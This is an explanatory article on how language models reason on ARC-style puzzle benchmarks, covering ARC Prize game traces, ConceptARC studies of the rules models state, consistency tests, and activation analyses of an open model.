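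The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated cd82 as a sand simulation or a colour-filling puzzle, and it mistook ls20, a game about combining keys, for Breakout. Across the runs, the two models compared the games to at least ten existing ones, including Tetris, Pong and Sokoban, and wasted moves testing whether they were similar. In Cattell's terms, crystallized knowledge interfered with fluid reasoning. Human players may start with similar comparisons, but ARC Prize did not analyse their thinking in the same way.

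In the third kind of failure, a model won a level without learning the game. Opus 4.7 beat the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly treating clicks as a way to teleport its character. The level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them. It still scored 2.04% on ka59. It scored only 0.15% on ar25, even though ARC Prize credits it with recognising by step 4 that two shapes in that game moved as mirror images.

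The claim about ar25 conflicts with ARC Prize's later account, in which Opus 4.7 took 136 moves to beat the first level and never stated the rule. The score confirms that the model was slow, because the public games have at most ten levels and the first carries at least 1/55 of the weight. A total score of 0.15% therefore means that Opus 4.7 took at least 3.5 times as many moves as humans on that level. It may have noticed the mirror effect early and failed to use it, or the two accounts may describe different runs. Either way, one quoted line from a trace is weak evidence of what a model understood.

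ARC Prize also found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, an error it calls "wrong compression", while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not turn them into a plan. On ar25, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or the Tower of Hanoi.

The way ARC Prize collected the reasoning traces may explain part of this contrast. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize took its traces from a separate "analysis mode" that encouraged the model to describe how it saw the game, which may have led it to list more ideas. ARC Prize's write-up gives examples of each failure but no counts, so readers can't tell how much the two models differed overall.

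### Algebra and shorthand in stronger models

Later models described the games more precisely. On ar25, Opus 4.8 wrote by the fifth frame that the blue object had moved three cells left and the orange one three cells right, as reflections about column 31. On dc22, it worked out that switches connected the parts of a maze, and beat three levels. Although it had stated a rule early, it misunderstood the fourth level and spent about 490 moves there, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another.

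With Claude Opus 5, ARC Prize's researchers saw behaviour they had not seen from a model before. The Decoder reported that it translated tasks into algebraic notation and formulated reflection equations on its own. MindStudio paraphrases an example in which the model expressed the centre of one object as twice the position of an axis minus the centre of another. This is the general formula for a reflection:

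mirror column = 2 × axis column − object column

With the axis at column 31, an object at column 28 has its mirror image at column 34. If the object moves to column 25, the image moves to column 37. The formula covers the movements Opus 4.8 had described in words and predicts positions the player has not tried. If the axis moves, as it can on the second level of ar25, the player only has to change one number.

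ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra turned games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for them. In the game s5i5, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 refer to coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded the coordinates of each control, or the player's position and direction and whether it was carrying anything.

ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, and singled out Astra's for their precision and density. Most of the published examples record positions, controls and plans, which a player needs but which do not explain how the game works. Good records are especially valuable in the Standard harness because it deletes old grids. A model trained on many games could learn to keep short notes for that reason alone. These points favour better record-keeping as the explanation.

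Bookkeeping can't be the whole explanation, though, because a player must find a rule before it can write it down. Opus 5's equation combines separate observations into a single rule, which Opus 4.7 failed to do in cd82. Opus 4.8 had already come close to the same equation in words, so the change looks more like a gain in precision than a new kind of reasoning. Correct predictions about moves that a model has not yet tried would be better evidence of understanding. With access to a code interpreter, Astra wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened. Such a check might have helped Opus 4.7 on ka59, where its theory of what a click did was wrong from the start.

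### Stated rules on ConceptARC

Grid puzzles allow a more systematic comparison because a task's designer can say which rule it was meant to test. ConceptARC, a 2023 benchmark, consists of simple ARC-style tasks organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", with 480 test grids. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives early scores of 91% for people, 52% for the winning program from an ARC competition and 25% for GPT-4.

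In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC. The models received each task as numbers or as an image, and had one attempt to give both the output grid and the rule in plain language. The researchers labelled each rule by hand as "correct-intended" if it captured the concept, "correct-unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. For comparison, they used unpublished answers from people who had seen the tasks as images in the original 2023 study.

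In one task, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote almost exactly that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another task, Claude had to find the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping ones, and chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box. That shortcut would have worked on the task's other test grids too, so testing on those would not have exposed it.

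With text input and no tools, o3 scored 77.1%, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People scored 73% on their first attempt (the earlier figure of 91% probably counted several attempts). With images instead of text, all three models scored between 4% and 6%. Access to Python raised o3's score on images to 29.2% but helped the other two little.

Many of the models' correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. With text and Python, this was true of 27.2% of o3's correct answers, 27.6% of Gemini's and 18.6% of Claude's. The figure for people was 7.3%, although the researchers could not classify another 18.8% of the rules people gave.

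For the runs with Python, the next table compares how often the answer was correct with how often the stated rule was the intended one, including when the answer was wrong. The text figures for intended rules are derived from the study's breakdown of correct and incorrect answers.

| Solver | Text: correct answers | Text: intended rules | Images: correct answers | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
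| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73.0% | at least 54% |

With text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended concept, because shortcuts also produced correct grids. o3's lead of about 20 points over Claude disappears when the models are compared on how often they found the intended rule. With images, accuracy understated how often all three models found the right rule, because they often described it correctly but then misjudged the size of the grid or the position of an object. Strict format requirements can also understate ability. Claude's text score without tools rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when Beger and colleagues accepted correct grids in other formats.

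An unintended rule can still be a reasonable one. Gemini decided which cells were inside a shape by checking whether neighbouring empty cells connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way. When four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average, so a noticeable share of the labels depends on who assigned them.

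The comparison with people is also limited because people saw colours rather than numbers. They had no colour numbers to exploit, and might have found the same shortcuts in a grid of digits. Beger and colleagues accept this, but reply that others have cited high scores on the numerical version as evidence of humanlike abstraction. In a preliminary test, they replaced the digits in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks with symbols such as "&" and "#". GPT-5.2's score fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. Part of the drop could be because the symbols are harder to read, as with GPT-3's lower score on random tokens.

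### Follow-up tests with 2026 models

A solver that has learned a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 with five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. Besides solving each task as usual, the models had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

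The models solved 63% to 89% of the tasks in the usual way but passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58%, a drop of 25 to 52 points for each model. The ranking also changed. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score, 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6% of tasks, compared with 20.6% for MiniMax.

Part of the drop occurs because each extra test is another chance to fail. To account for this, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had once passed every test. When it took the five different tests again, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when it took a single kind of test five times. Most of these failures would therefore have appeared through repetition alone, and only a small part came from having to use the rule in different ways.

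The researchers also report that models' answers often contradicted rules the models had correctly written as programs. When the program was correct but another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is almost guaranteed in these cases, because a wrong answer must conflict with a correct program. The models also took each test in a fresh conversation without seeing their program, so they had to infer the rule again. The finding does show that a model can write the right rule once and miss it the next time. No people took the five tests, so it is unclear how unusual this is.

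In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) found similar inconsistency on 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of the tasks but all ten on only 23%. A test with one or two grids per task would count many of these partial successes as full ones.

### Whether written reasoning matches the computation

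A model may reach an answer in one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it, and it did in at least 92% of the cases they could judge. A match shows that the rule is related to the answer, but a model could still find the grid some other way and then write a rule to fit it. The stated rules also varied between runs. On a sample of 48 test grids that each model tried three times, the rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of the grids, although the overall percentages stayed stable. For Astra, ARC Prize could read only the visible notes.

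Mondorf and colleagues examined the internal activity of open models instead of their written explanations. They recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activations just after it had read a task's examples, and tested whether tasks that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar patterns. In the middle layers, a task's pattern was closer to that of a task with the same operation than to that of a task with a different one 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell only to 71.6% when they compared tasks that looked alike, so visual resemblance does not explain most of the effect.

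The model's internal patterns followed these operations more closely than they followed ConceptARC's human concepts, where the figure was 64.5%. This fits the finding that models often solve tasks without using the concept the designer intended. But the patterns may play no part in producing the answer. To test this, Mondorf and colleagues suggest altering them directly, for example by shifting a recolouring task towards the pattern for moving objects and checking whether the model then moves the object instead.
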